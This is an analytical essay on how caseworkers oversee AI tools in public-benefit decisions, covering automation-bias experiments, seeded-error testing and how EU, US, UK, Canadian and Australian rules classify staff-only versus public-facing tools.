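Even 60% may overstate how often staff catch a particular mistake, since an average can combine errors they nearly always notice with errors they nearly always miss. The missed errors then affect the same kind of applicant every month. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes the same problem where several organisations rely on one model. Applying to another organisation then protects people much less than it would if the organisations' errors were independent, and the harm can concentrate on the same people or groups.

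*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), which focuses on hiring, questions whether shared algorithms raise the risk of excluding people from every opportunity. Caseworkers who share a manual and a trainer will also share some mistakes. But a rejected job applicant can usually try an employer that uses a different system, while someone refused food aid has no other agency to try and must rely mainly on an appeal.

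How much an appeal helps depends on whether the appeal official works from the original documents or from the same AI notes as the first official. Suppose 20 of the 200 people who get a wrong decision each month appeal. If the appeal official uses the original documents and catches 60% of the errors, 12 people get the right decision. If the official relies on the AI notes and catches 10%, two do. The other 180 people didn't appeal, so their decisions stay wrong in both cases.

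Checking the tool's output with a second AI model is no substitute for checking it against the documents. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models' answers were closer to one another than to the truth, and that more accurate models made similar mistakes.

When a tool repeats a mistake that affects many people, one successful challenge can expose it, as with the Dutch student-grants software. If the office has kept the tool's outputs, it can search them for the same wrong statement about taxi fares and reopen those cases without waiting for anyone to complain. An assessor can ask to see an example of cases reopened this way.

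### Experiments with doctors and lawyers

Most of the recent experiments on professionals who check a language model's output come from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial that closely resembles a seeded-error test. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients. They could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the patients.

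Doctors given error-free suggestions scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given suggestions with planted errors scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. That difference is averaged over six patients, only three of whom had errors planted in their suggestions. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three, the difference on the patients with errors was about 28 points. All the doctors had access to ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether those given errors did worse than they would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an earlier study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice did push accuracy below the unaided level.

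In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. They answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with links to medical sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When the physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases (65%). This figure overstates how well they would catch errors in general, because it leaves out the cases where the physician had been wrong too.

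*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number is growing each year. Lawyers know that judges punish this, and anyone with access to a legal database can look up a case, so people don't always check even when checking is easy and they have strong reasons to do it. The count can't be turned into an error rate without a total to compare it with, and some of the filings came from people without a lawyer.

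Automatic checking only partly solves the problem. In a test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors planted in legal briefs, but its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms was only 55%, which implies that about six in ten of its alerts were false. Newer models may do better. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a survey of research on legal AI, reports that automatic checkers reliably caught citations to cases that don't exist, but not citations that misdescribe real cases. None of the legal studies it covers measured how often lawyers catch a tool's mistakes.

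These results only partly apply to benefits offices. The doctors had the whole patient description and could use their own knowledge to judge whether a diagnosis was plausible. A caseworker, however expert, can't know that the cleaner is disabled if the notes leave it out, so officials may well do worse than doctors at checking summaries. They may do better at checking answers about rules, because they can look up the text. Neither medical study involved a backlog of real cases. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that research on oversight consists mostly of artificial checking tasks or theory, so an office has good reason to test its own staff.

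### Remedies and the evidence for them

Asking staff to record a judgement before they see the tool's output has some of the best evidence behind it, but that evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), summarising earlier work, reports that in one-off decisions such steps reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But three versions of this step failed among 373 participants judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The physicians in Chanda's study all recorded an answer first and still abandoned 17 of the 48 right answers.

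In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 US clinicians to see a language model's opinion either before or after giving their own. Those who saw it before scored 85% overall and those who saw it after scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups beat the 75% that clinicians scored without AI. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the model's opinion first did 8.9 points better. This doesn't contradict the case for judging first, because the trial measured average accuracy with a strong model, which scored about as well as the clinicians who used it. Someone who defers to a good model will usually score well but will miss its rare mistakes. Everett and colleagues also saw signs that the model adjusted its supposedly independent opinion towards the clinician's, so an office shouldn't feed a caseworker's first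 view into the tool meant to check it.

Recording a view before seeing the tool's output takes time, since the caseworker has to read the file, and users tend to dislike it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on wrong suggestions when they had to consider why the AI might be wrong, but found the most effective versions of this exercise frustrating. An office could require caseworkers to record a view only for refusals and a random sample of other cases. This step can't help with summaries, because a caseworker has no view to record until she has read something.

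Links to sources can help staff catch a wrong answer or persuade them to accept it. When Chanda's physicians thought that no source supported a wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought that a source did support it, they kept theirs in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so some may have found a source convincing because they already believed the answer. Even so, an assessor should include errors with plausible citations in the seeded test. Explanations don't always help either. In five studies with 731 participants, which *AI Watchdog* also summarises, they reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone. A link that opens the exact paragraph of a transcript makes checking that easy, unlike a link to a 50-page document.

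Warnings are easy to add but seem to have narrow effects. Scientific American describes a Boston University study in which students received a warning about ChatGPT's weaknesses in summarising academic sources and in complex maths. The warning made them more likely to check the summaries but not the maths. A general notice that AI can make mistakes will probably do less than a specific one, such as "this tool often leaves out disability".

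The Pakistani trial shows that training isn't enough by itself, but it had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the 20 hours of training helped. The benefit of experience is clearer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experienced staff are worth keeping as reviewers, but even the very experienced radiologists missed many of the errors.

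Rotating staff between working with the tool and working without it has the least direct evidence. *The oversight paradox* recommends it by analogy with pilots, who regularly fly without autopilot. The loss of skill among Polish colonoscopy doctors makes the idea plausible, but doesn't show that occasional practice would have prevented the loss. Rotation adds little work for an office that already hides the tool's recommendation in a random tenth of cases to measure its influence, because staff get the practice from those cases.

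An office can evaluate a remedy by giving half its caseworkers the new procedure before the seeded-error test. With 100 seeded errors in each group, it could measure the difference in catch rates to within about 14 percentage points, which is enough to detect a rise from 60% to 80%. If the remedy raises the rate by only five points, a single test probably won't detect the improvement, and the office may do better to fix the tool or stop using it for outputs that staff can't check.

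## How laws and government policies classify staff-only tools

Few offices deliberately add errors to a tool's output to test whether staff catch them. For most staff-only tools, the first judgement about risk comes from a legal or policy category, which determines whether the office must test the tool, publish anything about it or tell applicants that it exists. None of the main sets of rules exempts a tool merely because only staff use it. Most give some weight to having an official between the tool and the applicant, but they differ on what that official must do.

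### The EU AI Act and the purpose of a tool

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies particular uses of AI in eight areas, such as employment, migration and essential public services, as *high-risk*. One is evaluating whether people qualify for essential public benefits, or granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming those benefits. High-risk tools are legal, but their suppliers must meet standards for accuracy, data and human oversight. A public office that uses one must assess its effect on fundamental rights and tell people that it helps decide their cases.

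Under the EU AI Act, a tool's category depends on the purpose its supplier intends for it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that human involvement "has no effect on the classification". The Act requires human oversight of every high-risk system, so a supplier can't cite that oversight as a reason its system isn't high-risk.

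A supplier can use the *Article 6(3) filter* to keep a listed tool out of the category if the tool meets at least one of four conditions.

| Condition | Can be exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting visa documents into fixed folders | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improves finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different result |
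| Detects patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed eligibility checks for quality control | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
| Prepares for an assessment | Listing the legal provisions that apply to a benefit | Recommending a result in a particular case |

A tool that meets a condition doesn't need a separate assessment of how much harm it could do. But the Commission wants suppliers to read the conditions narrowly, because the filter is meant for tools that don't materially influence the outcome of a decision.

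A tool that profiles people loses any exemption. *Profiling* means using personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or economic situation. Using applicants' age and work history to estimate how likely they are to under-report income is profiling, but sorting them by age isn't necessarily. The rule also protects staff, so a tool that looks for inconsistencies in past decisions loses its exemption if it evaluates the officials who made them.

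### How the EU rules sort the four kinds of tool

Fraud flags on benefit applications are high-risk, even if a caseworker then investigates. The European Commission reasons that a flag determines who faces further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. These effects also make flags hard for a fair reviewer to undo. But a tool that detects incomplete forms and sends them back to applicants can be exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. Returning a form also delays the applicant, needlessly if the software overlooked a page she had sent.

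Tools that flag people or cases can fall outside the high-risk category altogether if they are used outside the Act's listed areas. A tool that picks tax returns for audit works much like a benefit-fraud flag, but tax isn't a benefit, and the Act's preamble keeps the administrative work of tax authorities out of the law-enforcement category. Tools that assess applications for permits or licences are also off the high-risk list, although lawmakers acknowledge in the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, that bias in these tools can shut some groups out of public services. The amendment does let suppliers and users process sensitive personal data, in exceptional cases, to look for bias.

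Tools that make recommendations on eligibility, set priorities for social housing or allocate hours of home care are high-risk, even when a case handler makes the final decision.

The Commission classifies chatbots for caseworkers by the answers they give. A chatbot can be exempt if it only points to the relevant legal provisions or internal guidelines, or if it retrieves a fact from the file, such as the applicant's age. A chatbot that answers legal questions about a particular person's application is high-risk, because the answer materially influences the decision.

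The cleaner's taxi fares show a problem with that division. Her caseworker got the wrong answer by asking a general question, and mentioning her disability would have made the question case-specific. So the general questions that keep a chatbot exempt can be more dangerous than case-specific ones. The supplier also has to choose a category before anyone uses the chatbot, though a caseworker could ask it both kinds of question in one morning.

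### The exemption for summaries

The exemption for summaries is the hardest part of the draft to reconcile with the evidence. The Commission treats a tool that summarises medical reports for a benefits decision as exempt, because it only summarises and the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. It also treats a tool that transcribes and summarises an interview as exempt, to the extent that the case handler is present and can check the summary. Yet Home Office specialists failed 22% of the asylum summaries they checked after the department launched its tool, and Rickman found that a model could play down women's health problems while inventing almost nothing.

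The reasoning is also hard to reconcile with another of the Commission's examples. Software that files visa documents can be exempt only if it doesn't hide any of them or label them more or less useful. Leaving a paragraph out of a summary in effect labels it less useful, and hides it from anyone who reads only the summary.

There is a reasonable argument for the exemption. If officials do read the original, a summary adds little risk, and the full set of high-risk duties might deter offices from using a tool that helps staff find their way around a 300-page file. But the exemption depends on what officials do, and the supplier claims it before the tool is in use. The condition about interviews is just as unreliable. In the invented food-aid office, the caseworker who decides the cleaner's claim may not be the one who took her call, and the official who hears her appeal was almost certainly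 not on the call.

The Commission's examples about benefits don't cover software that drafts decisions, but the four conditions for exemption settle the clearest cases. If a caseworker makes a decision and then uses the software to improve the wording of her letter, the tool can be exempt. If the software drafts a refusal with reasons before she has decided, it has evaluated the case, so the supplier can't claim the exemption for preparatory tasks.

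Tools can also lose their exemptions when they are combined. The Commission treats several tools as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision in a high-risk area, and it applies the same principle to AI agents that carry out linked steps. If the invented office feeds its interview notes into the tool that recommends approval or refusal, the note-taking software becomes part of a high-risk system. A component stays exempt only if it can be separated from the rest of the system and doesn't produce outputs that influence the examination of an individual case.

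### Who applies the EU rules, and from when

The supplier decides whether its tool is exempt, and an office that builds its own tool counts as the supplier. The supplier has to record its reasons, including why the tool doesn't profile anyone, and enter the tool in an EU database. National authorities can inspect the assessment, reclassify the tool and fine a supplier that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The Commission encourages offices to check the database before they buy.

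The Commission had proposed abolishing the duty to register exempt tools, but the 2026 amendment kept it. Suppliers now have to enter less information, according to the amendment's preamble and *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. The public will be able to see that a supplier has claimed an exemption, but the full reasoning stays in a document that the authorities have to request.

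The rules for the listed uses apply from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. They were originally due to apply from August 2026, but were delayed partly because the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards that suppliers need. The first of these standards was published in October 2026. The European Commission issued draft guidelines for consultation on 19 May 2026, and no final version appears to have followed by early December, so the examples could still change. Until December 2027, a benefits office in the EU can use a fraud-flagging tool without meeting the Act's high-risk duties, though data protection law already applies.

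### SCHUFA and scores that others rely on

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and significantly affects them. Exceptions include decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. For years, organisations could argue that Article 22 didn't apply to them because a person signed off each case.

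The EU Court of Justice narrowed that argument in December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but SCHUFA withheld the details, saying that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would not count as having made the decision and the lender did not know how the score was calculated.

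The same reasoning probably applies to a benefits office whose caseworkers nearly always follow a score, although the case involved two separate organisations. The ruling wouldn't ban the score, since national law often authorises benefit agencies to automate decisions, but that law would have to include safeguards for applicants. The reasoning is less likely to apply to summaries, which describe the facts but give staff no verdict to follow.

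The Court didn't say how much reliance is too much. The rate at which staff agree with a score doesn't show how much they rely on it, because they would often have reached the same decision without it. An office can estimate its staff's reliance by comparing refusal rates for low-scoring applicants when caseworkers can and can't see the score.

### "Principal basis" in US federal policy

US federal agencies follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) known as M-25-21. The memorandum classifies a use of AI as *high-impact* if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on things like rights, health or access to government services. The agency must test a high-impact tool before using it, write an impact assessment,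 monitor the tool, train staff and offer affected people human review and a chance to appeal. If the agency can't meet a requirement, it must stop using the tool unless its chief AI officer waives that requirement.

The memo lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including deciding benefit applications, checking whether people still qualify and detecting fraud. Translation is also listed if it directly informs an agency's decision, whereas the European Commission considers a tool that translates benefit applications exempt. An official can rebut the presumption by sending a written finding to the chief AI officer, who can reverse it. The agency must publish a summary of the finding.

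OMB states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, and the European Commission takes a similar position. But the EU category depends on the supplier's intended purpose, while the US category depends on how a particular agency uses the output, so the same product can be high-impact in one US agency but not in another.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, gives the most detailed explanation of "principal basis". *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, by OPM director Kupor (2026), calls the inquiry "functional, not formal", meaning that an agency has to identify what actually justifies the decision. If officials approve AI outputs without examining the underlying record, the output is a principal basis, regardless of the procedure manual. The use is also high-impact if an official's written reasons for rejecting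 an applicant merely repeat the AI's reasons.

A summary of a job application generally isn't a principal basis for a decision if the official reviews the application and uses it to justify the decision. A score can also avoid being a principal basis, but only if an official can trace it to the agency's adopted criteria and the applicant's answers, and certifying an untraceable score isn't enough.

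One of Kupor's conditions is that the official must be able to reach the same result from the source documents alone. An agency can test this by hiding the AI's output in some cases. The hypothetical office would fail the test in at least 600 of its 10,000 monthly cases, because the recommendation changed at least that many decisions. Without the test, the office could appear to meet the condition, since a caseworker can find something in the file to justify almost any of those decisions.

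Kupor doesn't ask for such a test, but he does ask for a documented workflow and quality sampling. The memo's model form states that an agency will reconsider if audits show that review isn't working. The memo's main aim is to speed up AI adoption, and Kupor opens it by warning that agencies may be hurting federal hiring by not using AI. It covers only hiring, and it gives OPM's views, not OMB's official determinations.

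Under the memo, staff must verify any flag that could remove a job candidate before they act on it, because delaying a job offer affects a person's access to employment. This principle also matters for benefit flags, because a caseworker's later review may justify the eventual decision but can't justify the delay a flag has already caused.

Agencies vary in how strictly they apply these rules. In *Who Governs Government AI?*, Langevin (2026) finds that M-25-21 drops the requirement to notify the public in plain language and the right to opt out, both of which were in the memo it replaced in 2025. M-25-21 also exempts small, short pilots. Langevin cites a 2023 study in which nearly half of federal agencies had failed to publish the required inventories of their AI uses, so compliance was uneven before the current policy.

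### Laws that reserve decisions for civil servants

M-25-21 doesn't bind the state agencies that run food aid, Medicaid and unemployment insurance. Older rules requiring merit-based hiring matter more for them. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) traces these rules to 1939, when Congress required states to hire social security programme staff on merit after complaints about late payments and political appointees. Lawmakers were trying to prevent patronage and weren't considering software.

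Since 1977, SNAP has had its own requirement that only staff hired under merit rules may interview applicants for certification or certify their applications. A study for USDA interpreted this to mean that a worker must make "the final decision on every case", although the regulation doesn't contain those words. The study concluded that software may prepare a case for a worker but may not approve, refuse or change benefits.

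The rules for unemployment insurance contradict one another. Guidance from January 2021 reserves four tasks for merit-hired staff: advising claimants on eligibility, analysing the facts for a decision, making the decision, and directly supervising anyone who does this work. It also forbids automated findings of fraud or overpayment. Ho and colleagues think this was probably a response to failures such as Michigan's, where an automated system accused nearly 40,000 people of fraud and was wrong about 93% of the time. But a federal handbook from 2012 allows automated decisions on some questions when the facts can lead to only one conclusion. During the pandemic, when some states had up to 33 times their normal number of claims, agencies had to either miss federal deadlines or risk breaking the staffing rules.

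A state that buys a recommendation tool can comply with the SNAP rule as long as a civil servant approves each result. The rule specifies who decides but doesn't limit how much the tool influences that person. The 2021 guidance also reserves the analysis of facts for civil servants, so a strict reading would bar a tool that analyses a claim for them.

Ho and colleagues argue that evaluation should provide protection that staffing rules can't. The US Constitution's guarantee of due process requires courts to consider, among other things, how likely a procedure is to deprive someone of a benefit by mistake. An agency can't know that without measuring the errors its staff make with and without the tool. On this view, a seeded-error test is part of an agency's legal duty. Courts haven't adopted the argument as a general rule, but lawyers can use it to ask an agency for these measurements.

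### The UK's two rules

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions completely, provided they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision, and have a person review it. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The new rules, in force since February 2026, treat a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The organisation judges this first, and the data protection regulator can disagree.

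The Act doesn't say how much a reviewer must do. It tells organisations to consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can add detail through regulations. This makes decisions based on scores easier to challenge than decisions based on summaries. A caseworker who glances at a risk score and clicks "refuse" has arguably not been meaningfully involved, but one who spends 40 minutes on a faulty summary clearly has, so in that case the applicant gets none of the Act's safeguards against automated decisions.

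The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a government policy, requires central departments and some other public bodies to publish a record of any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. This is the clearest official recognition that these two routes to harm are equivalent. DWP has published a record for its advances model, which claimants never use. But departments decide for themselves whether an influence is significant, and the standard carries no fines.

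### Canada and Australia

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019. It covers technology that "assists or replaces" the judgement of human decision-makers, including simple rule-based software. A department therefore can't avoid the directive just by saying that a program contains no AI, as the immigration department says of its Chinook software. It can still argue that a program isn't covered because it only displays information.

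Departments complete a published questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which gives the system one of four levels. The levels reflect how seriously a decision could affect people and how easily the department could reverse it. The system may decide alone at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. As in the EU, the risk level determines whether human involvement is required, and that involvement doesn't lower the level by itself.

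A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for mitigation gets a 15% reduction in its system's risk score. Level III starts just above 50% of the maximum score, so a system at 55% would fall to about 47% and land in level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. Most mitigation points depend on what the department reports about its own consultation, data checks and procedures, so completing the form thoroughly can lower the level more than having a thorough reviewer.

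The second version of Australia's policy for the responsible use of AI in government took effect in December 2025. It requires agencies to assess a use of AI if, among other triggers, it could materially influence administrative decisions or could significantly affect the public without human review. The first of these triggers covers staff tools, and the second mostly covers public-facing ones. From 10 December 2026, Australia's Privacy Act will require organisations to describe in their privacy policies the significant decisions in which software plays a part. These include decisions made by a person, if the software does something "substantially and directly related" to making them. People will learn which kinds of decision involve software, but not whether software was used in their own case.

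### The four kinds of tool under each rule

The table shows how each rule would apply to the invented office's tools if the office were in the country where the rule applies. Where the rules give no direct example, the entry is an inference from their wording.

| Rule | Fraud flag | Score or recommendation | Answers about the rules | Summary, transcript or draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, draft guidelines | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk if about a particular case, otherwise can be exempt | Exempt if the official reviews the source; high-risk if it recommends a result |
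| GDPR after SCHUFA | Covered if the flag alone stops payment | Covered if staff rely on it heavily | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| US M-25-21 | Presumed high-impact | Presumed high-impact unless the record justifies the decision | Depends on what justifies the decision | Depends on whether the official reviews the record |
| US staffing rules for SNAP | Allowed if staff decide the claim | Allowed if staff decide the claim | Allowed | Allowed |
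| UK law on automated decisions | Safeguards apply if the flag alone stops payment | Safeguards apply if review isn't meaningful | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| UK transparency standard | Needs a record | Needs a record | Needs a record if influence is significant | Needs a record if influence is significant |
| Canada's directive | Covered | Covered | Probably covered if about a particular client | Probably covered if it helps assess a client |
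| Australia's AI policy | Needs an assessment | Needs an assessment | Depends on its influence | Depends on its influence |

The rules agree most about flags and scores, which researchers have also studied most. The right-hand column has the most conditions, and nearly all of them depend on whether an official reads the original.

### Changing the category by changing the description

Suppose the invented office's supplier stops describing its product as a tool that "recommends approval or refusal" and starts describing it, in a new brochure, as software that "organises information relevant to eligibility". The screen no longer shows a recommendation, but it still lists discrepancies first for applicants the same model rates as risky, and supporting documents first for everyone else. This order will steer a caseworker who starts at the top of the screen much as the recommendation did.

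Under the EU rules, the new wording shouldn't change the model's classification, because the model still profiles applicants. But the supplier does its own assessment, so the wording may go unchallenged until an authority checks what the model does. Official statements can be just as selective, as the DWP's answer to Parliament about its fraud models was.

| Rule | Description that could avoid it | Evidence to ask for |
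|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "A general reference tool" or "summaries only" | The questions staff type, and how often they open the originals |
| GDPR after SCHUFA | "One factor among several" | Refusal rates for low scorers with the score visible and hidden |
| US M-25-21 | "An official independently reviews the record" | How often officials' written reasons repeat the tool's wording |
| US staffing rules for SNAP | "Prepares the case for a worker" | How long workers spend on a case before approving the result |
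| UK law on automated decisions | "A caseworker makes the final decision" | The share of seeded errors that caseworkers catch |
| UK transparency standard | "An office productivity tool" | Whether its output enters case files |
| Canada's directive | "Only displays information" | Which facts the display leaves out |
| Australia's AI policy | "Doesn't materially influence decisions" | A comparison of decisions made with and without the tool |

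Some of these descriptions will be true. A chatbot that only quotes the manual is a general reference tool, and the office shouldn't have to treat it like a fraud model. An assessor can identify the true ones by ignoring the product's name and writing one sentence about what happens to an applicant if the output is wrong. For the cleaner's interview notes, the sentence would be, "If the notes leave out her disability, she loses the medical deduction unless the caseworker reads the transcript." The assessor can then apply each rule to that sentence and ask the office how often caseworkers read transcripts.

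## Comparing staff-only tools with tools the public uses directly

An assessor can also write one sentence about what happens if a public-facing tool is wrong. For a chatbot on a city website, it might be, "If the answer is wrong, a landlord turns away a tenant the law protects." New York City's chatbot told landlords they could turn away such tenants.

### MyCity and GOV.UK Chat

New York launched the MyCity chatbot in 2023 to explain city rules to business owners. In 2024, reporters from the news sites The Markup and THE CITY asked it questions an owner might ask and compared the answers with the law. According to the chatbot, employers could take a cut of workers' tips, landlords could refuse tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers, and shops could refuse cash. All three are illegal in the city. The reporters could find these errors without documents or inside sources because anyone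 could use the chatbot.

New York City left its malfunctioning chatbot online. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) quotes Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small businesses, saying of an airline chatbot that had misled a customer, "That can't happen to government." City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reports that Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, called the city's chatbot "functionally unusable" and used its cost of about $500,000 as an example of waste. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that his office had no date for removing it when he announced its end, but Vice's *Zohran Mamdani discontinues NYC's troubled chatbot* describes it as gone. The mistakes were public for nearly two years before the city acted, under a new mayor who was looking for savings.

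The UK tested its chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, much more thoroughly. The chatbot uses the guidance on the government's main website to answer questions. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two pilots, in which 10,136 people used a web version and 641 used a version in the GOV.UK app. Experts and automated tools scored the answers, counting an answer as accurate only if it met every standard for published guidance. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. The chatbot also declines some questions, and it answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% covers only the questions it answered, about 79 out of 100 questions within its scope get an accurate answer, nine get a flawed one and 12 get none.

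These figures come from the agency that built the chatbot, and they describe its answers, not what people did after reading them. The agency says many of the inaccurate answers covered only part of the question. Such answers can still do harm, since an answer about medical costs that leaves out the exception for disabled people would mislead the cleaner as badly as a false one.

### The comparison, point by point

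| | Public-facing tool | Staff-facing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Who can filter a mistake | Software checks, then the reader | A caseworker with enough time and access to the source |
| How many people one mistake reaches | Those who ask about it | Everyone whose case involves it |
| Whether the person can notice | Sees the answer, but may not know the rule | Sees the decision, but not the output |
| Whether the person can challenge it | Usually no decision to appeal | Can appeal the decision, but seldom knows about the output |
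| Who is responsible | The agency, which tells users to check | The agency and the official who signs |

The strongest argument for staff-only use is in the first row. GOV.UK Chat has one software check on questions and another on answers, according to Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). In the pilots, these checks stopped all 508 attempts to trick it into an inappropriate response. But software can't allow for a disability that the user hasn't mentioned, while a caseworker can ask about it. Only the user can catch what the software misses. In the "human review" field of the chatbot's entry on the UK's public register of algorithms, DSIT, the government's technology department, says that users can check the linked pages.

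An agency may also watch a staff tool less closely than a public one. The Government Digital Service monitors its chatbot's live answers for problems. The Home Office has stopped testing the policy search tool that asylum caseworkers use, according to the Electronic Immigration Network. An agency has a strong reason to find a public tool's embarrassing answers before a newspaper does, but less reason to look for mistakes that only its staff will see.

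A mistake in a public tool doesn't always reach more people than one in a staff-only tool. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that about 7,800 people asked GOV.UK Chat 15,000 questions in the seven weeks before its official launch on 14 May 2026. They were just over 1% of the 563,000 registered app users reported in Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*. If the rates matched those in the pilots, about 1,300 of the answers would have been flawed, or roughly 190 a week.

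Campaigners estimate that the Home Office processed 70,000 asylum cases between April and July. If only a quarter of those had an AI summary, and 22% of the summaries were faulty (the share that failed the specialists' check), caseworkers received nearly 4,000 faulty summaries, or about 220 a week. The two standards differ, so this compares only the scale of the problem. The chatbot's use will probably grow, but asylum applicants, unlike chatbot users, can't opt out of a summary.

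Outsiders can check a tool that the public uses directly. A café owner who asks a chatbot about tips may not know that the answer is wrong, but a lawyer, charity or journalist can ask the same question and check the answer. The US government launched a chatbot on America.gov on 29 September 2026, and a doctor soon tested it with 37 questions on subjects such as vaccines and autism and published what it got right and wrong (Gounder, *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*). By 1 October, outsiders had also noticed that it no longer answered some political questions, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). By contrast, when US immigration officials removed "release" from the recommendations their staff-only tool could make in 2017, the public found out only through journalists and lawsuits.

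Even so, a public tool can harm people who never see it, just as a staff tool can. The waiter whose boss kept his tips and the tenant whose application a landlord rejected had no way of knowing that the MyCity chatbot had approved these actions.

People have a stronger right to challenge when only staff use the tool. An applicant refused food aid by a caseworker can appeal even if she has never heard of the tool the caseworker used. Someone who misses a deadline because of a chatbot's answer often has no decision to appeal, and may have no claim to compensation. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled that a retired US Navy welder couldn't recover six months of disability payments he had lost by following a federal employee's out-of-date advice on how much he could earn. The Court held that the advice didn't entitle him to a payment that Congress hadn't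 authorised. Wrong advice from a federal chatbot probably wouldn't either.

Companies have found it harder to avoid responsibility. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer its chatbot had misled about refunds for bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A staff-only tool at least leaves the applicant with an official decision that the agency has to defend. Green objects that officials can be blamed for a tool they didn't choose, but that is a problem between the agency and its staff and doesn't reduce the applicant's rights.

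### How an applicant learns that a staff tool was involved

A notice is the simplest way to disclose the use of AI, and a public-facing tool can easily show one in the conversation itself. In October 2026, New York City proposed a rule that would require businesses to tell customers when customer service is automated and let them speak to a person instead (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). The public doesn't interact with a staff-only tool, so an agency has to put the notice in a letter or on a form, and many agencies don't.

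The Home Office doesn't tell asylum applicants about its summaries. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion that three barristers wrote for the campaign group Open Rights Group, concludes that parts of this practice are likely to be unlawful, particularly where applicants don't know about the tools. It also raises a data protection problem, since people normally have a right to correct inaccurate information about themselves. No court has ruled on the opinion, but an applicant can't ask to correct a summary if she doesn't know it exists.

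Written reasons are a second possible source, but they explain the decision, not how the official reached it. They usually reveal that a tool was used only if it made a strange mistake. The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use* describes a Moroccan woman who said she had escaped a forced marriage and years of violence. She received a refusal that relied on a Home Office country report dated July 2021, but the judge who heard her appeal found no sign that the report had ever existed. In Canada, Mach's (2026) *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* reports that a Federal Court judge found that a "phantom" citation had undermined a decision to remove a man's refugee status.

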